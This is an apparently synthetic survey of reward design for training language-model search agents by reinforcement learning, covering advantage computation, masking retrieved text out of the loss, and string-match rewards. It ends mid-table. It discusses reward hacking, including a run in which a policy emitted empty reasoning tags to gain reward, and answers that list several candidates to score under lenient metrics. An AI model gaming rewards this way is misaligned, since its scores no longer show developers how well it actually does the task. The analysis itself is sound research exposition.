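# Reward design for reinforcement learning of language-model search agents

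## How a language model is trained to search by reward

A search agent is a language model that can issue search queries, read the results and then answer. Without search, a language model has only its parametric memory, meaning what it can recall from its weights, which ends at a training date and is patchy on obscure subjects. The first search agents relied on prompts that told them when and how to search, or on supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to imitate recorded examples of good searching. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that hand-written prompts do not adapt to unfamiliar tasks. Good recorded examples are expensive to collect in large numbers.

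Since early 2025 many developers have used reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts a question without being shown a good search, a program scores the attempt, and training then makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is mostly an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, so the model learns about searching only through its effect on that score. Much of the work on the subject starts from the recipe in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which uses an unusually simple reward.

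### One rollout

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, consisting of reasoning, queries, retrieved text and a final answer. The Search-R1 prompt instructs the model to put its reasoning, any search queries and its final answer in separate pairs of tags. The prompt does not specify which questions need a search.

In one published example, the question is in which city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. This is a two-hop question, because the model cannot write a useful query about the birthplace until it has the singer's name. The trained model writes that it needs to identify the singer, then issues the query "Curious fragrance information". When the model writes the closing search tag, the program halts generation, sends the query to the search engine and inserts the returned passages into the text between information tags. The first passage names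 Britney Spears. The model resumes generating with all the text so far as context, queries her birthplace, and receives a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. It then runs a third search, on the location of McComb, and answers "McComb, Mississippi", which matches the reference answer.

For comparison, Jin and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on the same data without a search engine. On the question, this model wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

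The second set of passages already held the complete answer before the model searched a third time. Jin and colleagues read the third search as self-verification, but it is equally a small case of over-search, meaning a search when the model already has the evidence. The reward does not help decide between these readings, because a correct answer receives the same reward after two searches as after three.

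A rollout also has an action limit, which Search-R1 sets at four. Each search counts as one action, as does the answer, so the example above used all four. If the model produces neither a valid query nor an answer, the program inserts the sentence "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and counts that as an action too. A rollout that reaches the limit without an answer receives no reward.

### The training objective

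The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over its next token. Write $x$ for a question, $y$ for a rollout, $r(x,y)$ for its reward, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. The objective is then

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

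The first part is the average reward over questions and rollouts. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. The penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point, so that it does not lose its fluency as it is trained for reward. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and is only 0.001 in Search-R1. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a theoretical paper on this family of methods, many implementations set it to zero.

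The search engine is separate from the policy. The passages it returns affect what the model writes next, but a retrieved-token mask excludes them from the training loss, so the loss is computed only on tokens the model produced.

### From a reward to an update

A reward is one number for a whole rollout, and the training algorithm uses it to raise or lower the probability of each token. The direction and size of the change depend on the advantage, which is how much better or worse the rollout scored than a baseline. The three algorithms commonly used for search agents differ mainly in the baseline they use.

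REINFORCE, from 1992, is the oldest of these algorithms. In its plain form, it has no baseline and raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to the rollout's reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, only the correct rollouts change the model.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a partial rollout. With the settings in Search-R1, and ignoring the KL penalty, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token, so tokens in the same rollout can have different advantages. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It limits the size of each update using the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the rollout was sampled. Once this ratio rises above 1.2 for a token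 with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 for one with a negative advantage, moving it further in that direction doesn't improve the training objective.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps this limit but drops the critic. It samples several rollouts for the same question, called a group, and takes the group's mean reward as the baseline. A critic is typically as large as the policy, so dropping it roughly halves the memory and computation of training, as Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, point out. For a group of $G$ rollouts the advantage of rollout $i$ is

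$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With an outcome reward, every token the model wrote in rollout $i$ receives this same advantage. In the fragrance example, training would reinforce the unnecessary third query as much as the two that found the answer.

Suppose that five rollouts answer one question and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.2, and the squared deviations from it, 0.64 once and 0.04 four times, sum to 0.8. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, divides this sum by the group size in its definition, which gives a variance of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.0, and each wrong one has −0.2 / 0.4 = −0.5. (Some code divides by four instead of five, which changes the values to about 1.79 and −0.45.)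 If four of the five had been correct, each of those would have received 0.5 and the wrong one −2.0, since the rarer outcome in a group always gets the advantage of larger magnitude.

If all five rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and so is every advantage. The model then learns nothing from the group, whether the answers were all right or all wrong. This is a practical concern for weak models. In the first steps of training, the 0.8-billion-parameter model of Jayadas and colleagues matched the reference answer in fewer than 5% of rollouts. If every rollout had an independent 5% chance of success, about 77% of groups of five would contain no success, and the true share would be higher because questions differ in difficulty. Lin and colleagues describe one remedy, a GRPO variant called DAPO that samples extra questions and discards those on which the rollouts are all right or all wrong.

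Multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number also changes nothing, because the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor. Paying 10 for a correct answer trains the model exactly as paying 1 does. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect either. (Variants that leave out the division by the standard deviation, such as Dr. GRPO, lose the first property and keep the second.)

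This can magnify a small extra term in the reward. If five rollouts are all wrong but one earns 0.1 for neat formatting, the advantages are again 2.0 for that rollout and −0.5 for the others, as if it had been the only correct one. If instead one rollout is correct and earns 1, two wrong ones earn 0.1 for formatting and two earn nothing, the advantages are about 1.99 for the correct rollout, −0.37 for the neat wrong ones and −0.63 for the rest. The bonus therefore matters little when the group contains a correct answer. Without one, even a tiny bonus can produce the same advantages as a correct answer would, and most groups have no correct answer when a weak model is trained on hard questions.

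### The benchmarks and the common test bed

Most of the experiments use the same seven question-answering benchmarks:

- Natural Questions (NQ): single-hop questions that people typed into Google, with answers in Wikipedia.
- TriviaQA: single-hop questions by trivia enthusiasts.
- PopQA: single-hop template questions about entities, many of them obscure.
- HotpotQA: crowd-written questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles.
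- 2WikiMultiHopQA: questions of two to four hops, built from Wikipedia text and structured data.
- MuSiQue: chains of two to four single-hop questions in which each step needs the answer to the one before.
- Bamboogle: 125 hand-written two-hop questions that Google's search engine got wrong when their authors tried them.

The headline figure is usually the plain average of the seven benchmark scores, which weights the benchmarks equally even though they differ greatly in size. Jayadas and colleagues count 51,713 questions in the full set. Bamboogle supplies about a quarter of one per cent of them but has a seventh of the weight in the average. One more correct answer on Bamboogle raises the average by about 0.001.

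The rest of the experimental setup also comes largely from Search-R1. The models belong to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family and mostly have 3 or 7 billion parameters. They come in a base version, which has only been pretrained, and an instruct version, which has been trained further to follow instructions. The search engine uses E5, a model that turns text into vectors, to find the three passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that are closest to the query. The models are trained on the combined training sets of NQ and HotpotQA, so the other five benchmarks test whether the skill carries over to different kinds of questions. A fixed corpus makes runs comparable, but it is a much more controlled environment than the live web.

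### What exact match alone achieved

*Search-R1* uses exact match as its reward, which is 1 if the normalised answer equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The reward has no term for format, searching or evidence quality. Exact match is also the evaluation metric, and the table gives its average over the seven benchmarks for three model sizes. Except where marked, the reinforcement-learning rows use the base model, and those for Search-R1 use PPO.

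| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 0.134 | 0.181 | 0.227 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.176 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Single-shot retrieval, no training | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| Search-R1 | 0.303 | 0.431 | 0.479 |
| Search-R1, instruct model | 0.325 | 0.385 | 0.433 |

The result for the 7B base model is 0.431, against 0.304 for single-shot retrieval, where the program searches once using the question as the query and the model answers from the results. Reinforcement learning without search reached 0.276. The advantage over single-shot retrieval is largest where one query is least likely to be enough. The score rose from 0.058 to 0.196 on MuSiQue and from 0.208 to 0.432 on Bamboogle, but only from 0.585 to 0.638 on TriviaQA.

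These two comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of learning to search. The retrieval baseline was not trained, so part of the gap may come from learning to phrase answers the way the references do. The other baseline was trained but had no passages to read. A model trained by reinforcement learning to answer from a single fixed retrieval would separate the two effects. The 7B base model's behaviour during training is more direct evidence. Over roughly the first 100 steps, its responses became shorter as it dropped filler text. After that, its reward rose and its responses lengthened as it searched more often, even though the reward had no term for searching.

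Other teams have had trouble reproducing these scores. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, repeated the training with the same data and retriever and obtained 0.403 instead of 0.431 for the 7B model, and 0.289 instead of 0.303 for the 3B model. They add that other independent reproductions also fell short. They then raised the 7B model's score by 0.019 just by using a prompt that does not ask for written reasoning before each action. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between systems from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one reward is better than another. Comparisons within one paper, with everything else held fixed, are stronger evidence.

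The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the choice of reward. In *Search-R1*, the 7B base model scored 0.431 with PPO and 0.350 with GRPO, which learned faster at first but then collapsed. The other three models scored about 0.01 higher with GRPO. The 7B base model did better with smaller GRPO groups, scoring 0.350 with a group of five, 0.363 with three and 0.410 with one. Jin and colleagues equate a group of one with REINFORCE, which is correct only if their code omits the baseline, because the formula as written would make every advantage zero.

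Xu and colleagues compared the algorithms directly on the 7B model, with exact match as the reward. REINFORCE averaged 0.437 with 1.35 searches per question, GRPO 0.433 with 1.44, and PPO 0.422 with 1.97. The accuracies are close, but GRPO often collapsed in training, and PPO searched about twice per question whether the question had one hop or several. They attribute GRPO's collapses to rewards that vary too much within a group to make a steady baseline, and PPO's needless searches to a critic that is too inaccurate over long rollouts to discourage them. This is an interpretation of the training curves, and it fits a little awkwardly with the textbook reason for using a baseline, which is to reduce noise. The evidence that GRPO is unstable is firmer, since both teams observed it.

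### Reward hacking and the other parts of the score

Every score of this kind is a stand-in for something harder to measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training from human preferences, calls learned reward models "proxy objectives", and the term also fits a string comparison. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at the task the reward was meant to measure, so whether a behaviour counts as hacking depends on the task the designers had in mind. A lucky guess from parametric memory is a success if they want only correct answers, but it counts as hacking if they want an agent that finds and uses evidence, because the agent gets the full reward without doing either.

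A rising reward curve is therefore poor evidence of progress by itself. Jayadas and colleagues trained one set of models to maximize word overlap with the reference answer, and another on the same score plus a floor of 0.1 for well-formed answers with no overlap. In one matched pair of runs, the version with the floor reached a higher peak reward (0.358 against 0.314) but a lower peak rate of exact matches during training (20.5% against 21.9%). The floor raised the reward by giving credit to well-formed wrong answers. On held-out questions, models trained with the two rewards did about equally well on average at equal training length, so in this case the floor made the reward curve misleading but had little effect on average performance.

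Xu and colleagues describe a run in which the policy produced more and more reasoning tags, many of them with nothing useful inside, and training then collapsed. In the ten steps before the collapse, the number of tags correlated with reward at 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. They suggest that the policy had learned to use the tags to get reward, which is plausible, but a correlation over ten steps cannot establish it.

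Designers have since changed or extended the exact-match reward. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, lists Search-R1 and ZeroSearch as using an outcome reward alone, and ReSearch and R1-Searcher as adding a format reward, which gives credit for the required tags or tool calls whether or not the answer is correct. The answer score can give partial credit for shared words (token F1) or come from a separate language model that grades the answer (a model judge). Some designers add a bonus for searching to counter under-search, where the model answers without a search that it needed. Others subtract a penalty that grows with the number of searches. The reward can also depend on the retrieved evidence. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by part of the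 Search-R1 team, added a small reward when the retrieved passages contained the reference answer but the model still got the question wrong. Designers can add several such terms together, or put the secondary ones behind a correctness gate, which counts them only when, or in proportion as, the answer is correct.

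## Keeping retrieved text out of the training loss

A search agent often writes only a small part of its rollout. In Search-R1, the retrieved text can run to 500 tokens, while a query and the reasoning around it may take a few dozen. PPO and GRPO come from settings where the model writes everything after the prompt, so by default they raise or lower the probability of every token in the rollout. Applied unchanged to a search agent, they would mostly train the model on Wikipedia passages. The retrieved-token mask prevents this by excluding those tokens from the loss.

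### What the mask covers

The mask is an indicator $I(y_t)$ with one value for each token in the rollout. It is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the search engine supplied it. In the PPO objective of Jin and colleagues, one rollout contributes

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{t} I(y_t)}\sum_{t:\,I(y_t)=1}\min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_t\Big)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio that PPO clips. The mask appears twice. It picks out the tokens in the sum, and it sets the divisor, so the average runs over written tokens only. The GRPO objective contains the same expression for each rollout in the group. There the mask also applies to the KL term, which therefore compares the policy with its frozen copy only on text that the policy wrote.

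Masking only stops the model from being trained to predict the retrieved text. The text stays in the context, where the model can still read it. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases and masks the returned rows, calls this crucial because later turns have to use the retrieved evidence. The model also keeps learning how to read retrieved text, because the probability of an answer token depends on how the network processed the passage before it, so an update on the answer changes that processing too.

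### Why retrieved tokens do not belong in the loss

The gradient of the average reward is the average, over rollouts, of the reward times the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. Suppose the search engine $\mathcal{R}$ returns passages $d_k$ for the query $q_k$. The log-probability of the whole rollout then splits into two sums:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{t:\,I(y_t)=1}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;+\;\sum_{k}\log P_{\mathcal{R}}(d_k\mid q_k)$$

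The first sum covers the tokens the model wrote. The second covers the search engine's responses, and its gradient is zero because the weights $\theta$ do not appear in it. If the search engine always returns the same passages for the same query, every term in the second sum is itself zero. The weights do affect which query the model sends, but the first sum already accounts for that because the model writes the query's tokens. Masking the retrieved text, which leaves only the first sum, therefore gives the correct gradient of the objective.

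Without the mask, the program also evaluates $\log\pi_\theta$ on the retrieved passages, as if the model had written them. The resulting error does not average out over many rollouts. For tokens that the model samples, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero, which is why subtracting a baseline from the reward does not bias the policy gradient. For text from another source, the average is generally not zero, and it points towards predicting that source better.

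This gradient is multiplied by the advantage, whose sign determines whether training makes the retrieved text more or less likely. In the fragrance example, the first passage lists the perfume's scent notes and the singer's earnings from the endorsement. After a correct answer, training without the mask would make the model more likely to recite both. If another rollout retrieved the same passage but answered wrongly, training would make the same true sentences less likely. In GRPO the two effects partly cancel, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. If all five rollouts retrieved identical passages, there would be little net effect. When the passages differ, the model learns to reproduce those that happened to accompany correct answers and to avoid reproducing the others. Plain REINFORCE with a reward of 0 or 1 has no negative updates, so the extra term would amount to fine-tuning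 on the passages from successful rollouts.

### A rollout with 50 written and 500 retrieved tokens

Suppose the model wrote 50 tokens of a rollout and the search engine supplied 500, and the rollout was the only correct one in a group of five, so its advantage is 2.0. With the retrieved text masked, each written token gets a weight of 2.0 / 50 = 0.04 in the update and the passages get none. Without the mask, the divisor is 550 and every token gets about 0.0036, for a total of 0.18 on the written tokens and 1.82 on the passages. The update on the query, the reasoning and the answer is then eleven times weaker, and ten elevenths of the total weight trains the model to reproduce retrieved text.

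The real imbalance is probably larger, because retrieved text is full of tokens that the model considered unlikely, and these produce larger gradients. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score in the network's output layer is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This is 0.1 for a token that the model wrote with probability 0.9, but 0.99 for a retrieved surname or date to which it assigned a probability of 0.01. *Selective Rollout* (2026), which trains agents with GRPO, describes large spikes in gradient size when the mask is missing and the environment returns unexpected text.

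A wrong rollout from the same group has an advantage of −0.5, and about −0.45 of that would be applied to its retrieved passages. Lowering the probability of text is riskier than raising it, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit. The clipping in PPO and GRPO limits this fall only within one batch of rollouts, because the next batch starts from the new probabilities.

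### How much the mask matters in practice

Jin and colleagues trained two base models by PPO with and without the mask. The table gives exact match on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | 7B, mask | 7B, no mask | 3B, mask | 3B, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.480 | 0.388 | 0.406 | 0.346 |
| TriviaQA | 0.638 | 0.567 | 0.587 | 0.484 |
| PopQA | 0.457 | 0.391 | 0.435 | 0.365 |
| HotpotQA | 0.433 | 0.325 | 0.284 | 0.241 |
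| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.382 | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.244 |
| MuSiQue | 0.196 | 0.108 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
| Bamboogle | 0.432 | 0.304 | 0.088 | 0.104 |
| Average | 0.431 | 0.343 | 0.303 | 0.262 |

On the 7B model, the mask raised the average by 0.088, or about a quarter, and every benchmark improved. This gain is much larger than the 0.028 by which Xu and colleagues fell short when they reproduced the masked result. Even without the mask, the trained 7B model beat single-shot retrieval without training, which scored 0.304. The trained 3B model beat single-shot retrieval only with the mask, since it scored 0.262 without it, against 0.270 for the untrained 3B baseline.

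Jin and colleagues call the improvement consistent, which is a slight overstatement. The 3B model did marginally better without the mask on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, although the Bamboogle difference is only two questions out of 125. Without the mask, the 7B model lost the largest share of its score on MuSiQue, where questions need the most steps, while the 3B model lost most on the single-hop benchmarks. Each condition was run with only one random seed, so this pattern may be due to chance.

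The training curves also favor masking, since in both models the masked run reached a higher reward and was more stable. When a run diverged, Jin and colleagues went back to its last stable checkpoint, so an unstable run could end up with less useful training. Some of the gap could therefore come from instability cutting learning short, and some from the model learning the wrong thing while training was still stable, but the final scores do not separate these two effects.

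Few published tests cover other models and algorithms. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the search engine during training with a second language model that writes documents in response to queries. That model's weights stay fixed, so the derivation applies as it does to a real search engine. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, with REINFORCE as their default algorithm and token F1 as the reward, and tested it with Google. The average exact match over the seven benchmarks was 36.07% with the mask and 34.53% without it. Masking scored higher, as in Search-R1, but the gap is about a sixth of the one on the 7B model and small enough to be due to chance.

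Two features of that experiment probably make the effect smaller. The simulated search returns five documents of about 30 words each, so the unwanted part of the loss covers fewer tokens. Text from a language model is also likely to be more predictable to the policy than a Wikipedia article. Neither team tested the mask with GRPO on external text, where partial cancellation within a group might reduce the harm further.

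Most later projects have adopted the mask without testing it again. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025), which trains small search agents with help from a larger model, takes the mask from Search-R1 and argues that training on retrieved tokens would misallocate the model's capacity. Jayadas and colleagues mask both the loss and the KL term in all their runs. The main support for masking external text is therefore the derivation. The experiments also support it, but they provide little evidence of how large the benefit is in general.

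*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) might seem to contradict all this. It studies agents that type commands into a terminal. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tunes one model on recorded commands alone and another on the commands and the terminal's output. The second model did better in the later GRPO training and kept more variety in the later parts of its commands, where the file names and options are. Fine-tuning on commands alone made the first model worse at predicting the terminal's output.

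The loss on terminal output in that experiment is ordinary imitation, applied before any reward is used, and it always makes the observed text more likely. Reinforcement learning without the mask, however, can make the same passage more or less likely depending on whether the final answer was right. Learning to predict an environment may well help an agent. If so, a separate loss that does not depend on the reward is a better way to teach this. Nobody seems to have shown that the result carries over to search agents, whose retrieved passages are much harder to predict than command output.

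### When the model writes its own search results

*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the search engine from training. In a single generation, the model writes a query, writes the "search results" itself from parametric memory, and continues until it answers. It uses the same tags as Search-R1, so a real search engine can supply the results after training.

In this setting, the derivation no longer supports a mask. Every token comes from the policy, so the log-probability of the rollout has no second sum. Masking the self-written results leaves out a real part of the gradient. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that play several roles, works out the error for tokens that the policy wrote. Apart from a difference in the length divisor, the bias is

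$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[A\sum_{t:\,I(y_t)=0}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

It is zero only if these gradients are uncorrelated with the advantage. In self-search they almost certainly are correlated, because a model that recalls the correct fact in its "results" is more likely to answer correctly. The mask removes the direct pressure to recall correct facts.

Masking still raised scores across six benchmarks (the usual seven without PopQA) when Fan and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by GRPO. The masked models averaged 35.2% and 43.1%, respectively. The 8B model also searched more often during training with the mask. Their explanation is that the mask prevents the model from simply copying retrieved information and so forces it to reason more. This is hard to reconcile with how the mask works, because copying a fact into the answer happens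 in the answer tokens, which the loss includes with or without the mask.

A likelier explanation is that the mask reduces noise, since GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a rollout, including those that had nothing to do with the outcome. In one published rollout, the trained 3B model was asked whether Dictyosperma and Huernia are both genera. It generated its own search results, which wrongly placed Dictyosperma, a palm, in the asparagus family, and then correctly answered yes. Without a mask, a positive advantage would have reinforced the false statement along with the correct answer. A biased gradient with less noise can train a model better than an unbiased one when each question has only five rollouts.

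The mask may also change how much of each kind of text the model writes. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained models to argue about moral questions and masked the models' thinking in some runs. With the mask, the thinking shrank from 392 to 265 words while the answers grew from 780 to 1,078. Without it, the thinking grew by 47% and the answers by 17%. Each condition had a single run and the task was very different, but the result shows that masking part of a model's own text can shift its writing towards the unmasked part. In self-search, a similar shift from long invented results to more queries would fit the higher search count. The smaller divisor works in the same direction, because it gives each query and reasoning token a larger share of the update.

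The self-written results still change during training when they are masked, because the same weights produce them and everything else the model writes. When Fan and colleagues had a frozen copy of the starting model write the results instead, the averages fell to 21.9% for the 3B model and 22.4% for the 8B. The model's recall apparently has to change along with its reasoning, and it can do so without any direct loss on the recalled text.

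*SSRL* also reports an experiment with the opposite result, using test-time reinforcement learning. This method trains the model on the benchmark questions without reference answers and rewards it for agreeing with the majority vote of its own attempts. The average exact-match scores are below.

| Model | Mask | No mask |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 54.9% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.7% | 44.8% |
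| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 40.5% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.3% | 48.4% |

Three of the four models did better without the mask, one of them by nine points. Fan and colleagues note that this contradicts their main result but do not resolve the contradiction. The noise explanation may resolve it. These runs used 32 rollouts per question instead of five, which averages out more of the noise, so leaving out part of the gradient does relatively more harm. The model also trains on the test questions, so learning to recite a useful passage directly helps. Neither point explains why the 8B Llama model still did better with the mask. Masking text that the model wrote is therefore a tuning choice that can help or hurt, and evidence from self-search should not count as support for masking real search results.

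### Building the mask

To mask retrieved text, a program has to work out who wrote each token, and a mistake usually produces no error message. Fan and colleagues mask whatever lies between the information tags, which is the only option when the model writes the whole rollout in one go. With a real search engine, the model can still write those tags itself. A rule based on tags would then treat invented results as retrieved and leave them out of the loss, so training would never directly discourage them. If a retrieved web page contained a closing tag, the rule would include the rest of the page in the loss.

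Jayadas and colleagues' program stores a rollout as a series of messages, each labelled by role, and includes only the model's messages in the loss, so it doesn't need to search the text for tags. This also excludes other text that the program inserts. In Search-R1, for example, the program inserts a sentence telling the model to rethink an invalid action. The model did not write that sentence, so by the derivation it belongs outside the loss, even though it is not a search result.

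Converting between text and tokens causes subtler faults. The same string can correspond to several token sequences, so if the program turns a rollout into text and later tokenises it again, it may not recover the sequence the model sampled. For example, the closing bracket of a search tag, which the model wrote, can merge with the line break the program added after it, producing a single token that neither of them wrote. Every later position in the mask is then off by one, and the probability ratio is wrong because it refers to tokens the model never sampled. *Selective Rollout* prevents this by building the mask during the rollout and storing it with the token IDs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, likewise builds the mask segment by segment and adds assertions to catch faults. A useful check is that the number of ones in the mask equals the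 number of tokens the model sampled.

A mask can mark the right tokens and still be misaligned. A language model's output at position $t-1$ predicts the token at position $t$. If the mask is aligned with the outputs instead of the tokens they predict, the loss includes the first token of each retrieved passage and omits the first token the model writes afterwards.

The mask for retrieved text also has to be combined with a padding mask, because programs pad short rollouts to a common length. *ReToolSQL* multiplies the two masks, so a token counts toward the loss only if both are 1. The attention mask, which controls what the model can read, must stay separate, because applying the retrieved-text mask there would hide the evidence from the model.

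Another half-correct version masks retrieved tokens in the sum but still divides by the rollout's full length. In the example, each of the 50 written tokens would get a weight of 0.0036 instead of 0.04. If every rollout had the same mix of text, this would only act like a lower learning rate. But a rollout with 1,000 retrieved tokens and 50 written ones would give each written token a weight of 0.0019, so rollouts that search more would influence training less, whether they succeeded or failed.

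### Credit across a masked passage

The mask has no effect on GRPO's shared advantage. PPO is more complicated, because it has to carry credit from the final answer back across the passage to the query that retrieved it. It uses generalised advantage estimation, which adds up later changes in the critic's prediction:

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

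Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $V_t$ is the critic's prediction, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ reduce the weight of distant tokens. Jin and colleagues set both to 1, so the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the final reward minus $V_t$, however long the passage is.

With $\lambda=0.95$ and a passage of 500 tokens, anything after the passage would contribute to the query's advantage with a weight of $0.95^{500}$, less than one part in a hundred billion. The advantage would depend almost entirely on how the critic's prediction changed over the first few dozen tokens of retrieved text. If the program also excluded retrieved tokens from the critic's own training, those predictions would be unreliable. A program can avoid both problems by skipping masked positions, so that the whole passage counts as one step between the last token of the query and the next token the model writes.

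The settings also determine how much credit a good query gets. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.3 before the query and 0.8 after a passage that contains the answer. With both settings at 1, the query gets an advantage of 0.7 if the final answer is right and −0.3 if it is wrong, even though it found the evidence in both cases. If $\lambda$ were 0 and the program skipped the passage, the last token of the query would get an advantage of 0.5 in both cases. This assigns credit more fairly but is only as reliable as the critic, and Xu and colleagues suspected that the critic was inaccurate over long rollouts.

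PPO programs often subtract the KL penalty from the reward token by token, so the mask matters there too. If a program applies the penalty to retrieved tokens, and the discount factor and GAE λ are both 1, the advantage of the preceding query includes the full penalty on those tokens. The model is then penalized for searching in proportion to how far its predictions of the retrieved text have drifted from those of the frozen copy. At Search-R1's penalty weight of 0.001, the effect is probably small, but it grows with the length of the passage and doesn't depend on whether the search was useful.

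## Rewards that compare the answer with a reference string

When the loss excludes retrieved text, what a search agent learns depends mainly on how the program scores its final answer. Most projects compare two short strings, the model's answer and a reference answer from the dataset. This takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same pair, but it compares spelling instead of meaning. Designers have used several versions, and experiments have given conflicting results about which one trains the better agent.

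### Four string scores

The program normalises both strings before comparing them, usually with the procedure from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. This procedure converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the", so "The Beatles." becomes "beatles".

Many questions have several acceptable answers. For an answer $a$ and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of references, *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) writes exact match (EM) as

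$$R_{\mathrm{EM}}(a,\mathcal{A})=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \operatorname{norm}(a)=\operatorname{norm}(a^*)\text{ for some }a^*\in\mathcal{A}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the answer has $m$ words, the reference has $n$ and they share $c$, precision is $c/m$, recall is $c/n$, and their harmonic mean is

$$F_1=\frac{2c}{m+n}$$

If there are several references, the program takes the highest F1. Word recall is $c/n$. Substring match, also called cover exact match, is 1 if the normalised reference appears inside the normalised answer and 0 otherwise.

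The table scores some possible answers against the reference "Barack Obama".

| Answer | EM | F1 | Recall | Substring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| President Barack Obama | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Barack Hussein Obama | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Obama | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Michelle Obama | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Barack Obama or Joe Biden | 0 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |

Exact match rejects the answers that include the title or middle name or give only the surname, although most readers would accept them. F1 gives these answers partial credit, but it also gives 0.5 to the answer that names the wrong person. Substring match can reward a wrong answer to a yes/no question. If the code compares characters instead of whole words, "I do not know" scores 1 when the reference is "no", because "not" contains "no".

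*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared F1 with a language model's verdicts on 1,176 answers and found that F1 rewarded some wrong answers and gave some correct ones 0. For a composer born on 2 June 1943, the wrong answer "June 3, 1943" scored 0.67, as did a birth date for a director that was two years off. Correct answers that scored 0 included "Second" where the reference was "2", and "Boycott" where the reference was "their nations boycotted games".

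They also list "56,000" against "56000" as scoring zero. Code that deletes punctuation would count this pair as a match, so the reward depends on small choices in the normalisation. Programs also differ in how they treat repeated words. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts every repetition, which gives "Paris Paris Paris" an F1 of 0.5 against "Paris". Wan and colleagues define F1 over sets of distinct words, which would give the same answer a score of 1.

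Lenient scores such as recall and substring match work well for evaluating trained models. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) compares string scores with a model judge on 171,228 answers. The judge accepted every exact match and another 32.0% of answers that exact match rejected. Recall tracked the judge closely, while exact match and F1 fell as the answers became longer. In *HiPRAG* (2025), a manual check of 100 answers agreed with substring match on 98. These scores can still be bad rewards, because a model trained on them can raise its score just by adding words.

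### What a hedged answer earns

Suppose a model has narrowed the answer to Paris or Lyon, each equally likely to be correct. If it names one of them, its expected score is 0.5 under all four rules. If it writes "Paris, Lyon", normalisation removes the comma and leaves two words, one of them correct.

| Answer | EM | F1 | Recall | Substring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One city | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
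| Both cities | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

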